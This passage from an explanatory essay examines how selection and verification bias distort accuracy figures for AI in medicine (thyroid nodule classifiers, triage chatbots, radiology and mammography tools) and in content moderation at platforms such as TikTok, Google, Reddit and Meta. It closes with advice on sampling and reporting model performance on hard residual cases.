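If the hospital uses only the 420 nodules with a surgical diagnosis, it gets:

sensitivity = 270 ÷ (270 + 6) = 97.8%

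specificity = 54 ÷ (54 + 90) = 37.5%

Surgeons removed 90% of the nodules the classifier called positive but only 10% of those it called negative, so its results on the removed nodules are misleading. It seems to catch nearly every cancer, but that calculation omits any cancers it missed among the 540 negative nodules that were not removed. It also seems to raise a great many false alarms because most of the nodules it correctly cleared are not counted.

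In 1983 the statisticians Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction. It takes the cancer rate among the removed nodules with each test result and applies it to all the nodules with that result. In the example, 75% of 400 positives gives 300 cancers and 100 benign nodules. For the negatives, 10% of 600 gives 60 cancers and 540 benign nodules. The corrected figures are:

sensitivity = 300 ÷ (300 + 60) = 83.3%

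specificity = 540 ÷ (540 + 100) = 84.4%

The correction is valid only if, among nodules with the same test result, surgeons are equally likely to remove malignant and benign ones. That is unlikely here, because a surgeon who removes a nodule despite a negative test usually has a reason, such as rapid growth. The 60 removed negatives therefore probably include a higher share of cancers than the negatives left in place. If the hospital has recorded growth, it can apply the correction separately to growing and stable nodules, but it can't correct for suspicions that surgeons didn't record.

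The next table keeps the estimate for the positive nodules and changes only the assumption about the 540 unremoved negatives.

| Share of unremoved negatives that are malignant | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, as the correction assumes | 83.3% | 84.4% |
| 2% | 94.7% | 85.4% |
| None | 98.0% | 85.6% |

The specificity hardly changes, so the hospital can be fairly confident that its classifier doesn't raise too many false alarms. But the sensitivity depends heavily on nodules that nobody has examined. The classifier may have missed six cancers or 60, and more calculation can't narrow that range.

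Published results for real classifiers follow the same pattern. *Comparing the diagnostic accuracy of Afirma GSC to ThyroSeq V3* (Dowell, Begum and colleagues, 2025) pooled 26 studies, first using only removed nodules and then counting every unremoved nodule that tested negative as benign. The table compares its results with those of the two validation studies.

| | Afirma GSC: sensitivity, specificity | ThyroSeq v3: sensitivity, specificity |
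|---|---|---|
| Validation studies, where the test had no influence on surgery | 91%, 68% | 94%, 82% |
| Pooled studies, removed nodules only | 94%, 42% | 96%, 40% |
| Pooled studies, unremoved negatives counted as benign | 96%, 86% | 97%, 83% |

Both tests look much worse in the middle row than they did in validation, probably because doctors trusted the negative results and stopped removing most of the nodules that the tests had correctly cleared. Dowell and colleagues warn that their higher figures depend on an assumption that probably inflates them. They also left out positive nodules that nobody removed, which would inflate the specificity too if many of those nodules were benign.

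### When a decision hides its own outcome

The same gap appears wherever a decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. A judge who jails a defendant before trial never finds out whether the defendant would have come back to court. In 2017 the computer scientist Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem. It affects training as well as testing, because a model trained only on removed nodules learns only about those a surgeon thought worth removing.

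The problem is especially hard to correct when the people deciding whether to operate knew something the data don't include. Yildirim and colleagues list suspicious ultrasound features, growth, pressure in the neck and the patient's own preference among the reasons for surgery at their hospital. Their tool graded one still image of each nodule. Even among nodules with the same grade, surgeons may have removed the ones that other evidence suggested were more likely to be malignant, so the Begg-Greenes correction couldn't be relied on.

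Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial remedy that uses differences between decision-makers. Suppose one surgeon removes 80% of indeterminate nodules, another removes 40%, and chance largely determines which of them a patient sees. The first surgeon's records contain diagnoses for many nodules like those the second would have left alone. Researchers can use these diagnoses to estimate what would happen if a model decided which nodules to leave. But they still learn nothing about the kinds of nodules that neither surgeon removes.

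Verification bias is common in research on medical AI. Cortes and colleagues reviewed 49 studies of tests for indeterminate nodules, including molecular and conventional tests as well as AI, and found it to be the most frequent flaw. They rated 31 of the studies at high risk in the part of the assessment that covers it. Wadie, Zakher and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, found the bias in 14 of 20 studies of AI that reads images at the bedside, in local clinics or in screening vans. When they kept only the six studies with a lower overall risk of bias, median sensitivity fell from 93.6% to 90% and median specificity from 90.6% to 85%. These drops are modest, but six studies of different diseases are a weak basis for estimating the effect of bias. None of the 20 studies measured whether patients ended up healthier.

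In breast screening, researchers can do more about the problem. A woman with a normal mammogram doesn't have a biopsy, but a missed cancer often causes symptoms before her next screening, and a cancer registry will record it. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, reviewed 13 studies covering about a million screening examinations and found that only seven had linked negative results to a registry. Elsewhere the review counts 11 studies that included cancers found between screenings, so the number is unclear. Without such follow-up, researchers can compare how many cancers two methods find, but not how many both miss.

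### Errors in advice about urgency

Unlike thyroid classifiers, which receive difficult cases by design, a health chatbot receives whatever people type, from sore throats to emergencies, so researchers can use it to see which kinds of cases a model handles worst. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 cases, and three physicians set the right level of urgency for each, on the four-level scale that AcuityBench later adopted. Half the cases had one right level, and half had two adjacent levels that were both acceptable. The researchers gave ChatGPT Health 16 versions of each case, varying details such as the patient's race and whether a friend had played down the symptoms.

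Among the clear cases, ChatGPT Health was least accurate on the least and most urgent ones. It was right 35% of the time when the patient could stay at home, 93% when a visit within weeks was enough, 77% when the patient needed a doctor within 48 hours, and 48% in emergencies. When two answers were acceptable, it gave one of them 96% of the time.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that models do worst where experts disagree, because the scoring was easier on these disputed cases, as it was on AcuityBench's boundary cases. The scores also hide a weakness. When a friend or relative played down the symptoms, the recommended urgency changed in 13% of the disputed cases, compared with 3% otherwise. Of the 32 changed answers, 30 were still acceptable, so they didn't count as errors.

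The emergencies were also harder than their place on the scale suggests. The 48% comes from only four descriptions of two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. One answer from ChatGPT Health mentioned the patient's rising carbon dioxide but treated his ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring, although the danger lay in how his condition was likely to develop. In 128 answers about textbook emergencies such as stroke, ChatGPT Health never understated the urgency.

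In mild cases, much of the problem was missing information. ChatGPT Health overstated the urgency in 95% of answers when it had only the symptoms, and in 34% when it also had findings such as test results. For a young man with a sore throat, it recommended more care than he needed in 13 of 16 answers when it had no test result for strep, a bacterial infection, and in none when it had a negative result. Without that result, a cautious doctor might also want to see the patient first.

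Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 cases to six general-purpose models, but not to ChatGPT Health. On the four emergency descriptions, the models understated the urgency in 17% of answers to the original exam-style prompt. The figure rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might and let the models reply freely, but it was 21% when the models had to answer the same rewritten messages with a single letter. Every free reply counted as an error told the patient to get care the same day, which the scoring placed in the 24-to-48-hour category. Following this advice is much safer than the word "error" suggests, though a few hours can matter in a severe asthma attack.

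The answer key may also be open to dispute. In a follow-up on 15 answers chosen because they were difficult to score, a physician's own choice of urgency fell within the accepted range only six times. This suggests that doctors would disagree in practice about some cases the benchmark counts as clear, though a sample of difficult answers can't show that most of the key is wrong.

Other tests make it seem unlikely that models generally fail to recognise emergencies. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models recognised emergencies well but often confused patients who needed a routine appointment with those who could stay at home. The 15 chatbots in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) also caught most emergencies and tended to overstate urgency. Linzmayer and colleagues report that most errors on AcuityBench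 were off by only one level. Trouble with mild cases is therefore the more consistent finding. It wastes patients' time and doctors' appointments but is less dangerous than missing an emergency.

### A language model in working clinics

All of these tests compared a model's advice with physicians' opinions about written cases, so there was no later outcome to check. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, reported on a language model used during real patient visits. The tool, AI Consult, checked clinicians' notes and warned them of possible mistakes, but the clinicians made the decisions. The study compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics.

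Independent physicians reviewed the records of a sample of visits and marked errors. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Patients in the two groups didn't differ significantly in how they said they felt afterwards.

The physicians' ratings are good evidence that the tool improved what clinicians wrote down and prescribed, but weaker evidence that it improved patients' health. A clinician warned about an incomplete note may add the missing details, which makes the visit look better to a reviewer even if the care was the same. There was no clear difference in how patients felt, but the tool may still have helped them. Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better anyway, so a benefit would be hard to detect. Suppose 4% of patients would still be ill a week later and the tool prevented a tenth of those cases. A study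 would need about 36,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

The results are also averages over mostly ordinary visits. They don't show whether the tool helped when a clinician was unsure of the diagnosis. A second opinion could be most valuable in those cases, but the physicians reading the records would also be most likely to disagree about them. Penda could find out whether the tool helps there by having clinicians record how sure they are before they see its response.

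### Leaving the clear cases to AI

Some medical systems use the reverse design, in which AI handles the clear cases and people concentrate on the rest. For example, Oxipit's ChestLink, certified in Europe in 2022, signs off normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. In a 2023 study, Danish researchers tested a commercial tool on chest X-rays from 1,529 hospital patients, using specialist chest radiologists' judgment as the reference standard. The tool classified 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays as abnormal, compared with 72% for the original hospital reports.

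The tool achieved this by being very cautious. It would have signed off only 130 of the X-rays, a coverage of about 8.5%. Of these, 120 were among the 429 normal X-rays. The other ten, or one in 13 of those signed off, were abnormal, one of them critically, although the hospital reports had missed many such abnormalities too. A hospital can find out how common these mistakes are by having radiologists reread a random sample of the X-rays that the tool signed off, as the insurance office can with its easy claims. Verification bias is therefore much easier to remove here than in studies of thyroid nodules.

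Breast screening has stronger evidence. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. In a large Swedish trial, MASAI, AI software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Sossavi and colleagues report that, in the early results, screening found 244 cancers among 39,996 women in the AI group, compared with 203 among 40,024 with standard reading. Slightly more women in the AI group were called back for further tests (861 against 817), but radiologists did 44% fewer readings.

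Finding more cancers at screening doesn't prove that a programme misses fewer dangerous ones, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The trial therefore also counted cancers that appeared between screenings. Its final results, published in January 2026, showed 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, but the results are good evidence that the lighter reading of low-risk mammograms did not lead to more missed cancers. Studies of thyroid nodules that were not removed can't easily provide this kind of follow-up.

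Other designs go further by letting software dismiss low-risk mammograms with no human reader. Most of the evidence for them comes from simulations on old mammograms. In a Danish simulation of 114,421 screenings, this approach would have removed 63% of the reading and avoided 541 recalls, but it would have found 779 cancers instead of 791. The results also depend heavily on how an organisation uses the software. In an Australian simulation, AI replaced one of the two readers for every mammogram, which halved the initial reading but roughly quadrupled the number of disagreements that another reader had to settle. Some of the time saved on clear cases would therefore go to disputes that the AI had helped to create. AI-supported reading is already in routine use in Germany, where a nationwide study reported 17.6% more cancers detected with no increase in recalls.

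Renewing routine prescriptions looks even more suitable for automation, because much of the decision can be reduced to rules. Software can check whether the dose has changed, whether the patient has had the necessary blood tests and whether a new drug interacts with an old one. In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic could renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without involving a doctor each time. The pilot excluded drugs that people often misuse, and doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each drug class.

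There was much less evidence at the launch than there was for mammograms. Doctronic told regulators that its treatment plans had matched doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, but deciding how to treat a new complaint is a different task from renewing an existing prescription. Agreement with doctors is also a weak standard for renewals if doctors often renew out of habit. It is hard to judge whether a patient still needs a drug, and a patient who takes an unnecessary tablet for another year may never give anyone a reason to check. Reviewing the first 250 renewals would catch obvious mistakes, but to find unnecessary renewals, doctors would have to examine a random sample of patients whose prescriptions the system had already renewed.

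## Content moderation: disputed posts and automated decisions

When a social media platform removes a comment as hateful, the closest thing it has to a reference standard is usually another person's reading of the same comment and rules. No test can confirm the decision the way a biopsy can confirm a diagnosis. Platforms also decide far more cases than courts or hospitals, so they have had good reason to automate the work.

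### One comment's path

Suppose a newspaper reports that football supporters from a neighbouring country left a town square full of rubbish, and a reader comments, "They should all go back where they came from." The reader might mean that the supporters should go home after the match, or might be attacking foreigners, which the platform's rules forbid.

The first check compares new material with material the platform has already judged. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a shared database of terrorist images. It stores a *hash* of each image, a short code computed from the file, so software can recognise a copy without judging its content. The football comment is new, so nothing matches. The second check applies keyword rules and finds no banned word. These two checks handle the cases that can be reduced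 to explicit rules.

A small classifier then puts the probability that the comment is hateful at 50%, which is too high to ignore but too low to justify removal. The comment goes to a language model, which checks it against the policy and recommends removal with low confidence, so a human reviewer makes the decision and removes the comment. The writer can appeal to a second reviewer.

Real systems skip or reorder these steps, and a user's report can send a post straight to a reviewer. Reviewers' decisions also supply the labels for training classifiers, so how they interpret the rules affects the earlier steps too.

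The comment may be less contested than it looks. If it was a reply to someone asking whether the supporters were staying another night, most reviewers would probably leave it up. A system that gives its model only the comment can't distinguish a case that lacks context from one people would disagree about even after reading the whole conversation.

### What reaches the large model

In this example, the language model receives the posts that simpler tools couldn't classify. The large cascades that companies have described instead select posts that look likely to break the rules, mainly because running a large model on everything would cost too much.

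*Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that TikTok uses to moderate videos. The first stage, a router that takes little compute, compares each new video with a bank of known high-risk videos and passes on only those that resemble one of them. This filters out 97.5% of the traffic. A larger model that can interpret images and text judges the rest.

The researchers tested the larger model on 50,000 videos drawn at random from those the router had passed on. This is proper validation because the model has to judge these videos in practice. Its best F1 score, which reflects both false alarms and missed violations, was 61%, compared with 37% for a conventional classifier. In a live trial on 12 kinds of violation, the system acted on 41% more videos, and a larger share of its actions were correct.

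The 50,000 videos can't show which violations the router missed. If 100 million videos arrived in a day, the router discarded 97.5 million of them, and one in 1,000 of those broke the rules, 97,500 violations would never reach the model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this risk. It is greatest for new kinds of violation, because they look least like the videos in the bank.

Google's system for advertisements is even more selective. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes a process that started with 400 million images from 30 days and sent about 400,000, or one in 1,000, to a large model. The process first selected images that resembled known violations or came from accounts with a record of them, then removed duplicates and sampled from each group of similar images. After the model's review, software copied its verdicts to near-identical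 images, which doubled the number of ads marked as violations. Any mistake the model makes can therefore spread to every near-copy.

The test covered one policy, on sexual and other content unsuitable for families. The system labelled about twice as many images as an earlier model and was more precise. It helped cut views of image ads that violated the policy by more than 15%. These results show that the system was useful, but not how it handled doubtful images.

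These two systems only partly support the selection effect. The models receive a very unrepresentative sample, but the gates choose content because it is suspicious, not because it is hard to judge. A plainly pornographic ad may reach Google's model just because the advertiser has broken the rules before.

In *Case as Judge* (2026), Lu, Li and colleagues at Xiaohongshu, the Chinese platform also known as RedNote, propose software that compares a new post with a library of 40,000 decided ones and finds the 16 closest. Each of the 16 that is similar enough to the new post counts as a vote for its own label. If none is similar enough, a person decides, whereas TikTok's router would treat an unfamiliar video as safe.

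The design isn't good at detecting disputes. If nine precedents favour removal and seven don't, the system removes the post just as it would after a unanimous vote. A person sees a divided case only if the votes are tied and the similarity scores can't break the tie, which never happened in the researchers' tests.

Lu and colleagues also show how much a post's correct label depends on moderation policy. Their benchmark has 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women, and 10,000 of them changed label when the policy changed. A model that was perfect under the old policy would have mislabeled about a fifth of the posts under the new one. The share may be smaller in everyday traffic, because the researchers built the benchmark to study such changes.

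### When Reddit's moderators disagree

The best evidence on disputed posts comes from Reddit, where volunteers moderate separate communities called subreddits with the help of bots. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) uses five years of public logs from 24 subreddits, most of them political or controversial. The logs contain 4,272,178 decisions to approve or remove content. The data end in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so that language models wouldn't affect the results.

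The researchers called a case disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, had taken opposite actions on it. Disputed cases accounted for 578,251 actions, or 13.5% of the total. The paper also describes this as one in seven cases, which is too high because every disputed case involves at least two actions. There were therefore at most about 289,000 disputed cases, less than 8% of the 3.7 million comments in the logs.

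Many disputes began when a bot applied a crude rule. One bot removed a comment containing "entrenched" because a filter for transgender topics searched for "tren". Another removed a comment in which a European jokingly called himself a "europoor". When a bot acted first in a dispute, it removed the comment 95% of the time, and a person usually restored it.

The share of disputes that the bots caused is less clear. By one count in the paper, 87% of disputes started with a bot and ended with a person. By another, 54% of the actions in disputed cases were in cases that involved only human moderators. These figures are hard to reconcile, but both leave many disputes that started with a bot and many that involved only human moderators.

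Moderators disagreed more often about rules that depend on intent. Trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones. They mostly agreed about formatting rules, such as a minimum comment length. When two moderators disagreed, the one who overruled the other had moderated for an average of 51 days longer, a small difference that may reflect experience or seniority.

Alipour and colleagues then tested six language models on a sample of 24,000 cases, half of them disputed. Each model received the comment, the subreddit's description and its rules, and had to approve or remove the comment. The researchers treated the last action in the log as the right answer and scored the models by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for approvals and removals. Tossing a coin would score about 0.5 if the two outcomes were equally common, and less otherwise.

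| Model | Undisputed, people only | Disputed, bot involved | Disputed, people only | Undisputed, bot involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Llama 8B | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

All six models did nearly as well on cases where people had corrected a bot as on undisputed human decisions, but clearly worse where people had disagreed with each other. This supports separating two kinds of case in an organisation's residue. Some are there because a rule is bad, and a model may handle these about as well as ordinary cases. For example, anyone who reads the comment about something being "entrenched" can see that the filter made a mistake. Others are there because people disagree, and on these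 the models did little or no better than chance.

Even on the easier cases, the models' score of 0.61 was not far above chance. This may be partly because they saw only the comment, while moderators could read the whole conversation. The reply "Glad to see we're on our way back up!" looks harmless by itself, but the moderators' final decision was to remove it. Some of the cases people disagreed on may therefore have been hard for the models because the models lacked context.

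The study treats the last moderator's action as correct, which also limits what the scores mean. If one moderator approves a comment and another then removes it, a model that approves it is marked wrong, even though a third moderator might have restored it. The study didn't test how often a new human moderator would match the last action. If that would happen about half the time, a score near 0.5 is due more to how disputed the cases are than to the models.

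Undisputed bot decisions aren't necessarily easy cases, and the low scores on them may partly reflect bot errors that nobody checked. In political subreddits, bots removed comments such as "I'm scrolling comments like an idiot" for containing an insult, and people rarely reversed these removals. A model that sensibly approved that comment would be marked wrong. The mix of outcomes may also affect the scores, because the researchers balanced approvals and removals across all disputed and all undisputed cases, but not within the four groups in the table. If undisputed bot decisions were mostly removals, random guessing would score below 0.5 on them, so the groups aren't strictly comparable.

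Alipour and colleagues also measured how much the text of a comment reveals about its outcome. They trained a smaller program to predict the final action and compared its forecast with one made without reading the comment:

clarity = log₂(probability after reading) − log₂(probability without reading)

Both probabilities are for the action the moderators finally took. If half of all comments are removed and the program gives a removed comment an 80% chance of removal, the clarity is about 0.7. If the program gives it a 20% chance, the clarity is about −1.3, which is negative because the text made removal seem less likely. By this measure, comments that people had disagreed about were less clear than comments with undisputed human decisions, while comments where people had corrected a bot were clearer.

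The researchers conclude that disputed cases are inherently hard and that better models may not help much. The first claim is plausible, but their measure of difficulty depends on one program that was given only the text. A newer model given the full conversation might do better, especially if it also had information about the community. Llama 70B's agreement with moderators on disputed cases ranged from about 46% to 60% across typical subreddits, which suggests that local customs explain part of the difficulty.

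Studies that focus on clear posts can give a very different impression. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) compared language models with the moderation service of Bluesky, another social network. On rudeness, the models matched the service on 84 to 91% of posts, about as often as human moderators matched each other. But to measure how many violations the models caught and how many acceptable posts they cleared, the study used only posts on which the service and two of the researchers agreed. Those figures are a good guide to how the models handle clear posts, but they provide little evidence about the kind that divided Reddit's moderators.

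### Clearing the easy reports

Thomas and colleagues at Google proposed using a language model to clear harmless posts so that people could concentrate on borderline ones. They tested this on a queue of posts that users had reported. About 90% of the reports were wrong, so reviewers spent most of their time on posts that broke no rule.

The team wrote one set of instructions for more than 20 policies and made it too broad on purpose. A policy against insulting people because of their race might become an instruction to flag any comment about someone's race. The model would then flag many innocent posts, but a person would check them. Posts it didn't flag could leave the queue.

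Over 30 days, the model and the usual reviewers separately judged 2,700 posts. The researchers estimated that the model could have removed 41.5% of the posts from the queue while still passing 95.1% of the violations to reviewers. The paper sometimes describes this as automating 41.5% of decisions, but the model's verdicts had no effect on what happened to the posts.

If 10% of the 2,700 posts broke the rules, as in the queue as a whole, there were about 270 violations. The model would have cleared about 1,120 posts, including 13 violations. That would have left reviewers with substantially fewer posts to check, and an error rate of about 1% among the cleared posts might be acceptable. But only 257 of the roughly 1,580 posts left to review, or about one in six, broke the rules. The others were harmless, so the reviewers' work would have shifted only partly towards borderline cases.

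As with other easy cases, reviewers can check cleared posts by rereading a sample. The main difficulty is spotting violations that look harmless. Researchers reread 100 comments that Google's reviewers had judged acceptable. They agreed in 77 cases, thought eight comments might break a rule, and couldn't judge the other 15 without more context.

In a larger test on human-labeled comments, the model matched the label 90 to 98% of the time, depending on the policy. It disagreed on 5,896 of 80,000 decisions. The researchers reread 400 of these and sided with the model almost as often as with the human reviewer. On hate speech, they sided with the model more often, by 49% to 43%. They weren't trained reviewers, so this doesn't prove that the model was right, but it does suggest that an accuracy score is least reliable on posts where the model and the reviewer disagree, since the label itself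 may be wrong.

### What platforms do now

By 2026, companies had gone beyond using AI only to clear harmless reports. In March, Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would deploy more advanced AI over the next few years to find severe violations such as scams and illegal content. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ quoted the company's plan to rely less on outside contractors for enforcement. The new tools are built on large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

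Meta quickly shifted content review to AI. In June, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported the company as saying that AI already did half of its content review. The 90% in that headline may be too broad. *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, describes it as a possible reduction in human review for certain types of content. The summary also reports that people usually handle appeals.

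Scams and spam are good candidates for automation, because reviewers often agree about them once they know the facts. But half of all review is a large share, and that figure doesn't show whether AI took over the clear cases or a mix of clear and disputed ones. If it took over the clear cases, Meta is using the reverse design on a very large scale. But if human reviewers used to receive only the cases older software couldn't decide, language models are now deciding many of those.

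Some Meta employees think the company's AI models are deciding cases they can't handle. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises a Guardian report in which staff said the AI systems miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and take down posts that should stay up. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations.

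Both accounts could be true. Suppose Meta tested 10,000 posts, of which 9,000 were clear and 1,000 depended on nuance, and people made 200 mistakes on the clear posts and 300 on the others, for a total of 500. If an AI system made 85 mistakes on the clear posts and 350 on the others, its total would be 435, or 13% fewer, even though it did worse on the difficult posts. Employees who deal with complaints would mostly see those 350 mistakes. Meta could settle the question by publishing separate results for clear and disputed posts, and for each language.

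### Why reversals undercount mistakes

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse. It separately requires them to give indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Both kinds of information are needed because the share of decisions reversed on appeal is not itself an error rate.

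Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts in a week, 1,000 of them by mistake. Users appeal 20% of the mistaken removals (200 posts) and 3% of the correct ones (270 posts). Reviewers restore 160 of the 200 posts removed by mistake and 27 of the 270 removed correctly.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of appeals that succeed | 187 ÷ 470 | 40% |
| Share of removals reversed | 187 ÷ 10,000 | 1.9% |
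| Share of removals that were mistakes | 1,000 ÷ 10,000 | 10% |

Neither the 40% that critics could quote nor the 1.9% that the platform could quote is close to the true figure. If the platform made its appeal form harder to find and appeals halved, reversals would fall to about 0.9% of removals without any improvement in its decisions. Meta employees told the Guardian that people now find it harder to get mistakes fixed, which could lower the share of removals reversed in the same way.

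These figures also leave out violations that the platform failed to remove. Under the EU's law, someone who reports a post can complain if it stays up, but unreported posts lead to no complaints. Like the thyroid nodules that surgeons leave in place, the missing cases aren't a random sample. People with time, confidence and a good command of the platform's language are probably more likely to appeal.

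A successful appeal on a disputed post may not mean the first decision was wrong. Suppose 60% of reviewers would remove a certain kind of comment and 40% would leave it up. Two reviewers judging it separately would disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). A platform that gave each appeal to a new reviewer could therefore reverse many of its decisions on such comments, even if every reviewer had read the rules carefully.

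The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review some of its decisions, is an even worse source of error rates because it chooses which cases to hear. The Board's rulings are more useful for finding unclear rules. In one case, Facebook had used a rule against praising or supporting dangerous people to remove a post that attributed a quotation to the Nazi propagandist Joseph Goebbels. The Board found that the rule gave no examples of praise or support and no list of the people it covered. The case would add only one mistake to a count of reversals, but the finding could improve decisions on thousands of similar posts.

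### Huang's case for reasons and participation

In *Content Moderation by LLM* (2024), the legal scholar Tao Huang argues that researchers pay too much attention to accuracy. Huang notes that an accuracy score needs a right answer, which researchers usually take from human moderators. But moderators often
 disagree, as do judges. The US Supreme Court decided 43 free speech cases in the 20 years to June 2024, and at least one justice dissented in 26 of them.

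Huang then separates easy cases from hard ones. An easy case has a clear answer, and the user wants the platform to reach it correctly and quickly. A case can be hard because the facts are incomplete, as when a moderator doesn't know whether "Cheesehead" refers to a fan of an American football team or is an old insult for the Dutch. A rule may be vague, as in the Goebbels case. Two rules may conflict, as they did when Facebook removed and later restored a famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. Following a rule's wording may also defeat its purpose.

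Large platforms limit what billions of people can say, but nobody elected them and no constitution gives them this authority. Huang argues that they must therefore earn acceptance for their decisions. In easy cases, they can earn it by being accurate, fast and open about how they work. In hard cases, where no answer will satisfy everyone, they should give good reasons and let the people affected take part, for example by commenting or appealing. On this view, language models are most useful for sorting hard cases from easy ones, drafting explanations, finding context for reviewers and helping users participate.

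Other researchers have taken up parts of this approach. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) makes the same division between easy cases, which are automated, and hard ones, where the model gives human experts reasons. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes a system that sends "Tough Calls" to senior reviewers and treats "Policy Gaps" as a signal to update the policy or retrain the model.

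A single accuracy figure is a poor goal for disputed posts, for the reason Huang gives. If Reddit's moderators are evenly divided about a comment, a model that predicts the last moderator's decision slightly more often doesn't make the outcome fairer, but giving the commenter a clear explanation and a chance to respond might.

The best objection is that somebody first has to decide which cases are hard, and that decision can be wrong. If a model treats the football comment as an easy case of hate speech, the platform will remove it in seconds without giving proper reasons. So accuracy matters even for hard cases, because it determines which users get the better process. Huang accepts that separating easy cases from hard ones may be difficult, but still lists it among the things language models can do well.

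There is some evidence that automated systems can't yet reliably identify disputed posts. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) tested a cheap commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text on 142,658 comments that several people had each rated for toxicity. The model's confidence was no better than chance at identifying the comments that divided raters most. When it gave a comment a 97% probability of being toxic, only 49% of raters agreed on average. On a smaller set of 435 comments, an ordinary language model's confidence did only slightly better than chance.

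Yadav also found a partial remedy, which was to measure the model's uncertainty on six narrower questions, such as whether a comment was a threat or an insult, instead of relying on one answer about toxicity. On the full set, this raised the score for detecting disagreement from 0.46 to 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. Specialised toxicity classifiers already detected disagreement fairly well without the extra questions, although some had been trained on the same collection of comments. Platforms may therefore be able to sort easy comments from hard ones, but they shouldn't assume that a general language model's confidence will do it.

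Huang could reply that users can do the sorting themselves, since a wrongly sorted case still gets the better process if everyone can ask for reasons and a second look. But this helps only people who appeal, and many appeals concern easy cases. In the invented example, 270 of the 470 appeals came from people whose posts did break the rules, while 800 people with a good complaint never appealed.

Staffing is another difficulty. If a platform receives 100 million posts a day and 1% of them are hard, having a person spend ten minutes on each hard post would take about 167,000 hours a day, or nearly 21,000 people working eight-hour days. A language model could write the explanations for much less money, but a fluent explanation doesn't prove the decision was fair. In the experiment on split appeals, the same model gave answers that named opposite winners, and a legal expert found no unsound analysis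 in them. A model could probably write equally good defences of removing the football comment and of leaving it up.

Reasons are more useful if the user can act on them. Suppose the platform tells the writer that it removed the comment because "they" seemed to mean foreigners in general. The writer can then point to the question about whether the supporters were staying another night, and the reviewer may see that the case was easier than it looked.

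## How to test and supervise a model on the residue

An organisation that wants to know how well a model handles the residue should draw its test cases from the residue. Suppose the insurance manager has time to check 400 claims. If she draws them at random from all 10,000, only about 60 will come from the residue, because it makes up 15% of the total. If the model is right on 70% of those, the 95% margin of error is:

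1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 60) = 11.6 percentage points

The model's true accuracy on the residue could then easily be 60% or 80%. If she draws all 400 claims from the residue, the margin of error falls to 4.5 points. She would have to check about 2,700 claims sampled from the whole month to get the same margin.

She can also draw a separate sample for each reason the rules left a claim open. Suppose 1,200 of the 1,500 open claims are unread letters and 300 are disputes, and she checks 150 of each. If the model is right on 96% of the letters and matches an officer on 50% of the disputes, she should report both figures. If she needs a combined figure, she has to weight each group by its size, which gives 87%, whereas a plain average would give 73%.

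### What to report

A single accuracy figure for the whole system leaves out most of what the manager needs. This table shows what a fuller monthly report might contain, using invented figures for an office whose model passes 300 of its 1,500 claims to officers.

| Decided by | Share of all claims | Two officers agree | True answer known | Right, where the answer is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 85% | 98% | 90% | 99% |
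| Model | 12% | 76% | 40% | 88% |
| Officers | 3% | 65% | 25% | 85% |

The model's 88% applies to only 480 of its 1,200 claims. For the other 720, the office has no true answer, and the column on agreement shows that many may be contested. An office can't fill in that column if only one officer checks each claim. As Elangovan and colleagues point out, a single opinion doesn't mean every expert would agree.

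To fill in the table, the office needs several kinds of test, and only some of them work on contested claims.

| Test | Claims with a true answer | Contested claims |
|---|---|---|
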